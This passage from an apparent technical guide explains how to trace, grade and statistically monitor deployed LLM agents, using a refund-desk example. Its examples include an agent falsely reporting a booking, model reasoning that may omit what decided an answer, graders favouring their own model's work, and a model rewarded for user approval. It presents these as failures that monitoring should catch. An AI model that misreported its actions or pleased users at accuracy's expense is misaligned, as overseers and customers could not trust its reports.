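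The conventions also define an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, that attaches a grader's verdict to the response it concerns. The event can hold a score, a label such as "fail", and an explanation such as "refund issued outside the 14-day window". OpenTelemetry only stores the verdict, so another program or a person has to do the grading. With the verdicts stored alongside the traces, an engineer can find every refund response that was graded a failure and compare the documents the system used.

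Agreed names don't guarantee comparable numbers. The developer Dan Holloran describes a problem with token counts in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026). Providers often keep a cache of recently processed input and charge less for reusing it. The conventions count cached tokens as part of the input, as OpenAI does, but Anthropic reports them separately. If 1,500 of the 1,800 input tokens in the last model call came from a cache, OpenAI's figure would be 1,800 and Anthropic's 300. A team that put both figures in the same chart would wrongly think that Anthropic's model had used a sixth as many input tokens. The harness should add Anthropic's separate counts together before it writes the span.

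Holloran also warns about retries. If an overloaded provider rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, the span should cover both. A span that starts at the second attempt shows a fast call even though the customer waited through both.

OpenInference, from the observability company Arize AI, is an alternative set of conventions that also uses OpenTelemetry's formats. It labels each span with a kind, such as LLM, retriever, tool or agent, and has its own field names, such as `llm.model_name` for the model. The two sets overlap considerably and are becoming more alike. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes a "dual-write" option that adds OpenTelemetry's fields alongside OpenInference's own, and a test program that checks the result against the official list. A team can therefore choose between the two sets based mainly on the tools it already uses.

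### The conventions' status in December 2026

OpenTelemetry still classes its generative-AI conventions as "Development", so names and definitions can change, and they have changed often. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and each of the next four versions added something, including the evaluation event in 1.38 and the retrieval span in 1.40.

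OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for its GenAI semantic conventions in May and moved the definitions there in June so that they could develop on their own schedule. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only links to the new repository. Some writers seem to have mistaken the move for a finished standard. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Shah, 2026) reported on 22 June that the project had stabilised the conventions that month. It also listed `gen_ai.system` among the fields, although version 1.37 had already replaced it. When Boyu Wang checked the new repository on 21 August, it was marked Development and had no official release. Holloran reported on 4 December that everything in it was still marked Development.

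The label matters because old and new names can coexist in one system. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry says libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old names unless a team asks for the new ones. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` silently misses every run that uses the old name, `gen_ai.system`. Teams can keep their recording libraries at fixed versions, or rename fields in a collector, a program that receives telemetry and processes it before passing it on. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes the second approach.

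Companies are adopting the conventions anyway. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public trial in October 2026 of sending traces from its Claude platform to customers' own tools. Adding the recording code to each new agent framework takes engineers a lot of time, so OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of it. Its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a process in which agents write the code, a tool checks its output against the conventions, and engineers review the result. It seems reasonable for most teams to use the conventions now, provided they record which version produced each trace.

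### Storage and sampling

Text takes far more storage than times and token counts, especially when an agent resends its whole history. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens, the run contains 100,000 tokens of distinct text. But if every span stores the full input of its model call, the total is 500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200), or about 10 million tokens, a hundred times as much. Storing each message once and referring to it from the spans avoids this repetition.

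For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting a reference to it on the span. This also lets a team give more people access to the timings than to the customers' messages. The project hasn't settled how to write the reference. It advises libraries to offer content for upload whether or not they keep the span, so a careless team could discard a trace and leave the customer's messages in storage with no reference to them.

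Sampling, or keeping only some traces, is the usual way to control cost. Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace when it starts. This takes little computation, and every other service can read the flag in the request header to determine whether to keep its spans. Under the conventions, fields such as the operation and the requested model should be set at the start of a span so that the sampler can use them, but the outcome of the run is still unknown at that point. If the refund agent makes ten wrong payments among 10,000 conversations a day, a random 1% sample will catch about one every ten days.

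Tail sampling waits until the run has finished, so it can keep every trace that was slow or expensive or that ended in an error. The collector has to hold all the spans until then, which is easy for a five-second refund and harder for an agent that works for hours. A tail sampler that uses only status and duration would not single out the kettle refund. To catch it, the shop would have to run a quality check first, such as comparing the delivery date with the current refund window, and pass the result to the sampler.

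Keeping the interesting runs also distorts the statistics. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 runs contain an error, and 100 of those end in a wrong refund, as do 190 of the other 9,500. The shop keeps all 500 runs with errors and a random tenth of the rest, which gives 1,450 traces with about 119 wrong refunds. The failure rate in this sample is 8.2%, compared with 2.9% across all runs. The shop can correct the estimate by counting each randomly kept trace ten times, which gives 100 + 19 × 10 = 290 wrong refunds, as long as it has recorded why it kept each trace.

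### Personal data

Messages are not recorded by default, partly because they are large and partly because they are likely to contain personal details. Tool arguments and results can be just as sensitive, since an order lookup may return a name and address. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Boyu Wang advises teams to write rules before they start recording content, covering where they may capture it, what they will filter out, where it can go, how long they will keep it and who can read it. Laws that require some operators to keep logs can limit how much a team may leave out.

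Redaction, which means removing sensitive details before storage, works best on data with a fixed form. A collector can recognise most card numbers and email addresses by their pattern. Pattern matching is less reliable for a sentence like "the kettle was for my sister, who has just come out of hospital", which contains no name but may identify someone to a person who knows the family. A language model can catch more of these cases but will still miss some.

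If a team deletes a customer's name from every trace, it can't see that the same person received three refunds. Teams usually replace the name with a code that stays the same in every trace. The code should depend on a secret key stored separately from the traces. With an ordinary hash, anyone could recover a value such as a phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match.

Often the team doesn't need the customer's words. The shop could have explained its wrong refunds from the policy document's identifier, the number of days since delivery and the amount paid. It makes sense to record fields like these for every run and to keep full conversations for a smaller sample and a shorter time. The right fields depend on the product, though, because a document identifier that reveals nothing about a customer when it refers to a policy might do so when it refers to a patient's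 file.

### Logged reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A trace that includes this reasoning can look like a full explanation, but sometimes the text is missing. The count of reasoning tokens added in version 1.41 of the conventions doesn't reveal their content, and Boyu Wang notes that agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning.

Even when the reasoning text is available, the model generated it and may have left out whatever settled the answer. If the agent wrote "19 days is within the 30-day window", an engineer could check this against the document in span 2 and find the old policy. "I approved this because the photo shows a crack" is harder to verify, since the agent might have approved the refund without any photo. The engineer could run the case several times with and without the photo and compare the decisions. Logged reasoning is useful for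 deciding what to check, but the inputs and actions in the trace are stronger evidence of what happened.

### Searching very long records

An engineer can read the nine spans of the kettle refund in a minute, but not 10,000 such traces a day. One run of a research or coding agent can fill hundreds of pages. Several tools therefore use language models to read the records.

Transluce, an AI research organisation, describes its tool Docent as a way to summarise, cluster and search agent transcripts, the full text of what the agents wrote and did in each run. In a typical analysis, a model first answers a question about each transcript separately, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A second step then groups the answers by cause. The shop could ask whether each agent applied a refund window other than 14 days, and then group the cases by the document the agent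 used. The interface shows the inputs, prompts and outputs of each step, so a user can check how Docent arrived at a group.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and the company Meridian Labs, presents a tool for analysing what happened within a single long run. The researchers worry that when analysts use a model to read transcripts, their choices of model, categories and unit of analysis may lead to findings that nobody can reproduce. The tool therefore keeps the categories in a file that analysts can reuse for every run of the same kind of task. Some of its scanners copy facts from the transcript, such as token counts and messages from the human operator, without using a model. Others use a model to label what the agent was doing at each turn. Transect puts the facts and labels on one timeline, with links back to the original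 text.

The researchers tried it on an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 that had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents, which the main agent started and gave tasks to. The labelling model classed only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. About three-quarters of the tokens used for new work were for writing and reviewing the manuscript. Roughly 22,000 tokens, less than 0.2% of the total, were for thinking up solutions.

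The agent may have done very little original thinking, but Pilditch and colleagues give other possible explanations. Each output received only one main label, so a hypothesis in the middle of a debugging step would not be counted. Some of the reasoning may also be missing from the transcript. The labelling model, also Claude Opus 4.7, classified every output five times and gave 82% of them the same label every time. The labels were therefore fairly repeatable, but the researchers had no human labels to check whether they were correct.

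The more mechanical scanners had gaps too. One found 922 times when an agent read a file that another had written, two-thirds of them in the manuscript folder. It could not determine the purpose of 558 of these reads, partly because it missed direct messages between agents and file access through some commands. The figures are most useful for showing a reviewer where to start reading. The case was also an evaluation rather than a live product, and a shop with thousands of short conversations would get more from a tool like Docent.

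Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of system, describes the main steps. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Clio groups similar descriptions, summarises each group and drops groups with too few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or too few users. Another model then rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5.

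Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could still get through if several of these steps fail on the same material. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying any one person. The protections also make rare faults harder to find. With a minimum of 50 conversations per group, a fault that affects ten customers a day would stay hidden for five days, even if Clio grouped every case correctly. Clio would help the shop discover that customers had started asking about gifts, but an engineer would still need the trace to find out why one of them got the wrong refund.

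## Scoring live outputs when there is no answer key

A trace shows that the refund agent paid a customer £39 and what it wrote to them, but someone still has to decide whether the payment and the message were right. Unlike a stored test case, a live customer's message doesn't come with an expected answer. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the acceptable reply can even depend on who is asking. Teams therefore use partial substitutes for the missing test oracle, each of which misses different kinds of errors.

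### Checks in code

The cheapest substitute for an answer key is an ordinary program that checks properties every correct run must have. For instance, it can check that the agent opened only the customer's own orders, that the refund did not exceed the price, and that the amount in the reply matches the payment record.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no reservation. Checking the database catches this error, which someone reading only the reply would miss.

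Code can check more where a business has written down its rules. If the refund window is 14 days, a program can work out from the delivery date whether a refund was allowed, and it would have caught all 12 of the shop's wrong refunds. The program must take the window from the current policy, because one that used the same outdated document as the agent would have passed all 12.

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that compares decisions with a written rule book, using invoice processing as the example. Code checks for skipped validation steps and values taken from the wrong source. A language model then checks the decision against the rules. If it finds a violation, the system runs the check twice more and reports the violation only if all three runs agree.

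Strict checks can also reject good work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. After staff fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Simple programs also can't measure whether a reply was clear or kind.

### Relations between outputs

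A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives the example of paraphrased questions, which should get consistent answers. The shop could rewrite the kettle complaint in angrier words and check that the decision stays the same.

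A property-based test checks a rule that must hold for every input, such as "refunds on an order never add up to more than its price". A program generates many inputs to try to find one that violates the rule.

The shop can use metamorphic tests on live traffic by rerunning a sample of yesterday's conversations with altered wording, in a test copy of its system where the refund tool moves no money. It should also rerun the original conversations several times, since the agent may make different decisions even when the wording is identical.

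Paraphrasing a request reveals inconsistent decisions but misses mistakes the agent makes every time. An agent that always reads the old 30-day policy will make the same wrong decision for both wordings. Changing the delivery date from 10 days ago to 20 tests for that fault better, because under the current policy the change should turn a refund into a refusal. The test works because the tester used some knowledge of the right answer to define the relation. Huo and colleagues consider both methods useful foundations for testing agents, but say that nobody yet has a comprehensive framework for handling an agent's randomness.

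### Model graders and what they read

For qualities that code can't check, teams often use a model grader. It receives the material to score and a rubric, a written description of what to look for, and returns a verdict, usually with a reason. Commey estimates that scoring 1,000 outputs costs over $1,000 with people, $10 to $50 with a model and about a cent with an exact-match check. Anthropic recommends using a separate grader for each quality and allowing it to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing.

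A grader can read the final answer, the steps leading to it or the whole conversation. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares the first two on a simulated refund desk. Mohammadi copied correct runs by a scripted agent and planted one of six faults in each copy, making 50 copies per fault. The table shows how much more often each method flagged the faulty copies than the correct originals, in percentage points.

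| Planted fault | Rules in code | Model reading the request and reply | Model checking every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the order again instead of the policy | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Paid without checking eligibility | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Paid an unauthorised amount | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stopped before acting | 100 | 66 | 96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0 | 16 | 18 |

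The first four faults left the reply unchanged. The model that saw only the request and reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags don't show that it detected the faults. A test of a grader on known failures should therefore include a correct version of each case.

The model that checked every step raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but it rarely compared the reply with the record. Mohammadi used small models and artificial faults, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But no model can detect a fault that leaves no sign in the material it reads.

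Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the designer didn't expect. Mohammadi's results support this. A rule that tools be called in a fixed order caught every run in which the agent skipped the policy, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the other rules. The shop should probably require only steps that matter in themselves, such as checking eligibility before paying.

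Other failures are visible only across several messages. Suppose a customer orders a latte, mentions a dairy allergy and then says to confirm the order anyway. A polite confirmation looks fine if the grader has not read the earlier messages.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations to study the automatic evaluation of a deployed ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers found 23 defects and the automatic gate reported none. In another set of 220, the model grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the basket or the confirmation step, but filed 113 of them under brand voice because its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a broken hard-coded rule. The company needed to add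 the missing categories and connect the scores to the gate before a more capable grader could help.

### User ratings

Customers can also score the agent. A complaint or thumbs-down may reveal a problem nobody expected, and it comes with a real example. Anthropic warns that this feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and that customers rarely explain what went wrong.

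Suppose 9,000 of the day's 10,000 conversations go well. If 2% of satisfied customers and 20% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the shop gets 180 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. Its approval rate is 47%, even though 90% of conversations went well. If a larger button then doubles the response rate among satisfied customers only, approval rises to 64%, although the agent has not changed.

Ratings also measure whether customers are pleased, and a wrong decision can please them. A customer who gets a refund 19 days after delivery, despite a 14-day policy, has good reason to click thumbs up. OpenAI had a similar problem when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval. Ratings are more useful for choosing which conversations to read than for estimating quality, and the shop still needs a random sample to find mistakes that customers like.

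### Error analysis

A team has to know how its product fails before it writes graders. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, says a common mistake is to write a rubric before looking at any data. The alternative is error analysis, in which people read a sample of traces, name the failures, group them and count them.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, set out the steps of error analysis. A reviewer who knows the business reads at least 30 traces and writes free-form notes on what went wrong. The reviewer concentrates on the first failure in each trace, because it may have caused the later ones, then groups similar notes into named failure categories and counts the notes in each. After the first 30 traces, a language model can search for more examples, which the reviewer accepts or rejects. The review continues until new traces no longer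 add or change categories. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied traces.

The shop's list might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Failure | Traces out of 100 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets a detail from an earlier message | 9 | Model grader that reads the whole conversation |
| Uses an outdated policy | 6 | Code check on the document's edition |
| Promises a payment date the shop can't guarantee | 4 | Model grader that compares the reply with the payment record |
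| Greets the customer twice | 3 | Edit the prompt, no grader |
| Reveals another customer's address | 1 | Code check on every conversation |

The address leak gets a grader because it is serious, even though it happened only once. The double greeting is more common but not worth checking for continuously.

These counts are a rough guide to priorities. If a failure affects 5% of conversations, a random sample of 30 traces has a 21% chance of missing it (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Choosing traces for variety helps find rare failures, but the counts then no longer estimate how common each failure is.

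Giving the whole job to a language model is risky too. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". A model might group these complaints under general "performance issues", and the team would miss a recurring problem with slow replies.

### Criteria change during grading

Some experimental evidence supports reading outputs before fixing the criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several code checks or grader prompts for each. It then keeps the versions that best match a person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine developers who worked with language models tried it, mostly on a named-entity extraction task with 100 tweets.

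Five of the nine developers changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted old ones. One developer said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two at first rejected any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Others weren't sure how to treat "Nike" when it came from the hashtag #Nike. Another twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

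The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour on a task that most participants had not chosen. People who have run a product for a year may have firmer views. Even so, a team that changes a criterion should ask why it changed and regrade earlier examples so that the labels don't mix two standards. The criterion "most entities" may describe what users need, or the reviewers may have got used to the model's mistakes.

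Later work tries to make revision easier. Husain describes a tool that rechecks earlier traces each time a reviewer identifies a new failure. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool called Attune and argues that, for numerical scores, reviewers must first find criteria in the outputs and then compare outputs with different scores to learn which criteria separate them, and that the resulting rules must account for every output.

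Once the criteria are reasonably settled, it helps to write them out in detail. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make a grader's scores more consistent when the wording of its prompt varied. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between the model grader's scores and human experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62.

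### Checking a grader against human labels

To test a model grader, people label a sample of outputs as good or bad and compare their labels with its verdicts. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts independently labelled 100 agent runs without seeing the grader's verdicts, using exactly the information the grader had. If the experts had known more, some disagreements might have come from information the grader lacked instead of from its judgment.

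A grader's overall rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If people judge 90% of outputs to be good, a grader that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time. It is better to measure sensitivity, the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and specificity, the share of bad outputs that it fails. Some studies, including Mohammadi's, define sensitivity as the share of faults detected, which reverses the two terms.

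The observed pass rate combines good outputs that the grader correctly passed with bad ones that it missed. If *p* is the true share of good outputs:

observed = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected pass rate:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose the shop's grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and scores 1,000 conversations before and after a fault appears.

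| | Truly good | Good and passed | Truly bad | Bad but passed | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 810 | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| After | 800 | 720 | 200 | 40 | 76% |

An observed 83% corrects to (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.63 / 0.70 = 90%. The true rate fell by 10 points, but the dashboard shows a fall of only 7. The grader makes the product look worse than it is in both periods. If fewer than two-thirds of the conversations were good, it would make the product look better than it is, because the bad outputs it passed would outnumber the good ones it rejected.

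The correction needs a grader that does better than chance. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the verdicts carry no information about the true rate. This happened with the coffee brand's gate in the batch where it flagged nothing, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction could recover the true defect rate from those results.

### How accurate graders are

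Published measurements of how accurately models judge outputs vary too widely for any one figure to apply generally. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models on judging feedback for 366 incorrect programs by high school students. The models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. At those rates, a 10-point fall in the share of valid feedback would lower the share judged valid by about 2 points.

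Some graders are too harsh instead. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures that its graders had reported over six months. The second model didn't confirm 94% of them. It could have been wrong, but an audit of 4,002 flags on synthetic test cases found only 24 real failures. When failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. If 20 of 10,000 conversations are bad, a grader that wrongly fails 1% of the good ones will raise about 100 false alarms.

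The team chose the best model for each grader and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear, serious violations counted. They also often ran a grader up to five times and reported a failure only if every run agreed. The graders then raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 were real failures. They also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set of invented cases. Because the team had tuned the graders on the cases that produced the 88 flags, the graders may raise more false alarms on new traffic. Neither set shows how many borderline failures the graders now miss.

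Model graders also respond to features unrelated to quality. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own outputs. More capable models are less biased but not neutral. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest model's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases and found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several.

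A grader that scores one live reply at a time can still favour its own model's work or longer replies, though position bias doesn't arise. *FrontierFinance* left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because the corresponding grader showed signs of favouring that model's work. The shop could choose a grader from a different model family than the agent's, and check whether longer replies pass more often than shorter ones that people judged equally good.

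Adding graders helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes* found that votes from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for another, and that majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy. MagicSchool's unanimity rule serves a different purpose. It makes failures harder to report, which removes unstable false alarms but risks missing real failures that are less obvious. Different models from the same company may not be independent either. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two GPT-6 graders agreed with each other far more often than with graders from another family, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

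Some model graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts and a model scored how well AI agents made predictions when planning experiments. Across individual traces, the model's scores correlated with the two experts' at 0.59 and 0.72, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.65.

### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

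Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and their errors carry over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this. Suppose the shop measured its grader on 100 good and 100 bad conversations, then used it to score 10,000 live ones. The corrected rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 human labels, so scoring more live conversations would barely reduce it. Lee and colleagues' method suggests dividing the same 200 labels into about 155 good and 45 bad conversations, which would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

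If the shop instead ignored the grader and had people label 200 randomly chosen conversations, the margin would be only about 4 points. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with real data. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, none of the seven graders they tested gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a grader based on GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate.

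The grader is more useful for tracking changes. Both pass rates depend on the same sensitivity and specificity, so much of the error cancels when the shop subtracts one from the other. The estimated 10-point fall has a margin of error of only about 2 points. The shop can also reuse its labels every day, whereas an estimate based only on human labels needs new ones each time.

The correction works only if the grader's error rates on good and bad outputs are the same as when the team tested it. It still holds if the share of bad outputs changes, but Lee and colleagues show that several alternatives do not. It can fail if the kinds of bad output change. Mohammadi's step-by-step grader caught every skipped eligibility check but only 18% of invented promises. If failures are split evenly between the two, its specificity (the share of bad outputs it catches) is 59%. If nine out of ten are invented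 promises, it is 26%. A new prompt that stops the agent from skipping checks could therefore make the old correction wrong.

Human labels also contain mistakes. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated model answers relied on length and the number of references, and that their judgments shifted between rounds. Even rare mistakes can distort a grader's measured specificity. Suppose a perfect grader scores 900 good and 100 bad outputs, and people mislabel 5% of each. They will label 140 outputs bad, though only 95 of those are, and the perfect grader's measured specificity will be 68%.

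*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this if the team knows how often people err and if the grader's mistakes are independent of human mistakes. The second condition is doubtful when both the grader and people favour long answers. A more practical remedy is to have a second person recheck the cases where the grader and the first label disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

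### When the grader changes

The grader usually runs on a rented model, which its provider may update. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one grader's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to spend time establishing that the product had not got worse.

Smaller changes are harder to recognise. Suppose an update makes the shop's grader stricter, so that its sensitivity falls to 0.80 and its specificity rises to 0.90. With 90% of conversations still good, the observed pass rate drops from 83% to 73%. The old correction then gives an estimated true rate of 76%, and the shop looks for a fault that doesn't exist.

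*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed "anchor set" of outputs with human labels and regularly having the current grader rescore some of them. The outputs and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the grader. The shop could then re-estimate sensitivity and specificity on its own anchor set, and the correction would again give 90%.

Li tested the method on stored data with two real changes to a grader. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt disturbed the main quality scores, it was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. If the anchor scores and the product's scores shift at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the grader, so it can miss a real fault in the product. People would have to read some recent conversations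 to check for one. The anchors also become outdated. A set collected before customers began asking about gifts won't show how an updated grader handles those conversations.

The shop should use a dated version of the grader's model where it can, and score the anchors with both the old and new versions before switching. It also has to allow for chance variation in the anchor scores. Li found that the common method of repeating a standard statistical test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

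## Telling a real change from random variation

On Monday the refund agent handles 80% of a graded sample correctly, and on Tuesday 77%. The agent may have got worse, or the drop may be due to chance, different customers or a stricter grader. Before the shop looks for a fault, it needs to know how much the pass rate varies when nothing is wrong.

### Where the variation comes from

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the layers at which an agent's behaviour can vary, using a refund agent as an example. The most familiar layer is token sampling, the partly random choice of each word. A different token early on can lead the agent to ask a question instead of looking up the order, and every later step builds on that choice.

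Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most probable token, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in model serving. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but starting with 1 and adding the two small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is rounded away.

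Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*, named this as the main cause of varying replies. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the post explains that the batch size varies with the load on the server. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had instead blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order. The remedy is to rewrite the operations so that they add in the same order at every batch size, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes doing for one serving program. A team that rents its model has to rely on the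 provider to make this change.

Rounding changes a reply only when two tokens are nearly tied, which happens many times in a long chain of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a 2024 maths competition and 1 point on a set of 500 maths problems. The competition has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than 3 points. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit numbers.

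Tools and data add variation that no model setting can remove. For example, an order lookup may time out in one run and succeed in the next.

The mix of requests changes too. Suppose the agent gets 85% of ordinary refunds right but only 35% of refunds for gifts. If gifts make up 10% of requests, the overall pass rate is 80%. If their share rises to 16% before Christmas, the pass rate falls to 77%, although the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. Finally, the grader also makes mistakes, and its provider may update it.

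### The error in a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test cases as a random draw from all the cases that someone could have written. If a system passes a share *p* of *n* independent cases, the standard error of the pass rate, its typical distance from the true rate, is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 cases and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If the shop tests two versions on separate sets of 200 cases, the difference between their pass rates has a margin of error of nearly 8 points.

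The formula understates the standard error when cases are related. Suppose the shop's 200 cases are 50 complaints, each worded four ways. An agent that misreads one wording will probably misread the others, so the four results contain less information than results from four separate complaints. If each group has *m* cases and results within a group have correlation *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.5, the factor is 1.58, and the 200 cases give only as much precision as 80 independent ones.

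Miller gives a general version of the correction for groups of any size. The corrected standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice as large on maths problems translated into several languages. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked most questions in six wordings and treated each question, rather than each wording, as the independent unit. The same applies to live traffic, where one customer may start five conversations about the same kettle.

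Even a corrected interval usually omits the uncertainty from the choice of grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models grade the same 141 replies from a safety benchmark. Differences between the graders contributed 44% of the variance in the estimated score, and their disagreements over particular replies contributed another 17%. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real margins were roughly two to three times as wide as those errors implied. Adding cases doesn't help, since the same grader scores them all. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt would nearly halve the error, at nine times the cost.

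Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the model under test, so adding questions would help more than improving the grader. This seems to contradict Messing, but Kaplan kept the grader fixed and measured changes, whereas Messing studied how much a score depends on a team's choice of grader. The shop's comparison of Monday with Tuesday is like Kaplan's, since using the same grader on both days largely cancels its errors. Messing's wider margin matters more when the shop tells someone that its agent is 80% accurate.

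### Comparing versions on the same cases

Some cases are hard for every version of a system. If a team runs two versions on the same cases and compares the results case by case, differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 146 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 36 |

The pass rate fell from 80% to 75%. Treated as two separate samples, the fall is 5 points with a margin of 8, which could easily be chance. But only 18 cases changed, and 14 of them got worse. The margin for the paired difference is about 4 points, so the fall is probably real. (If each of the 18 had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.)

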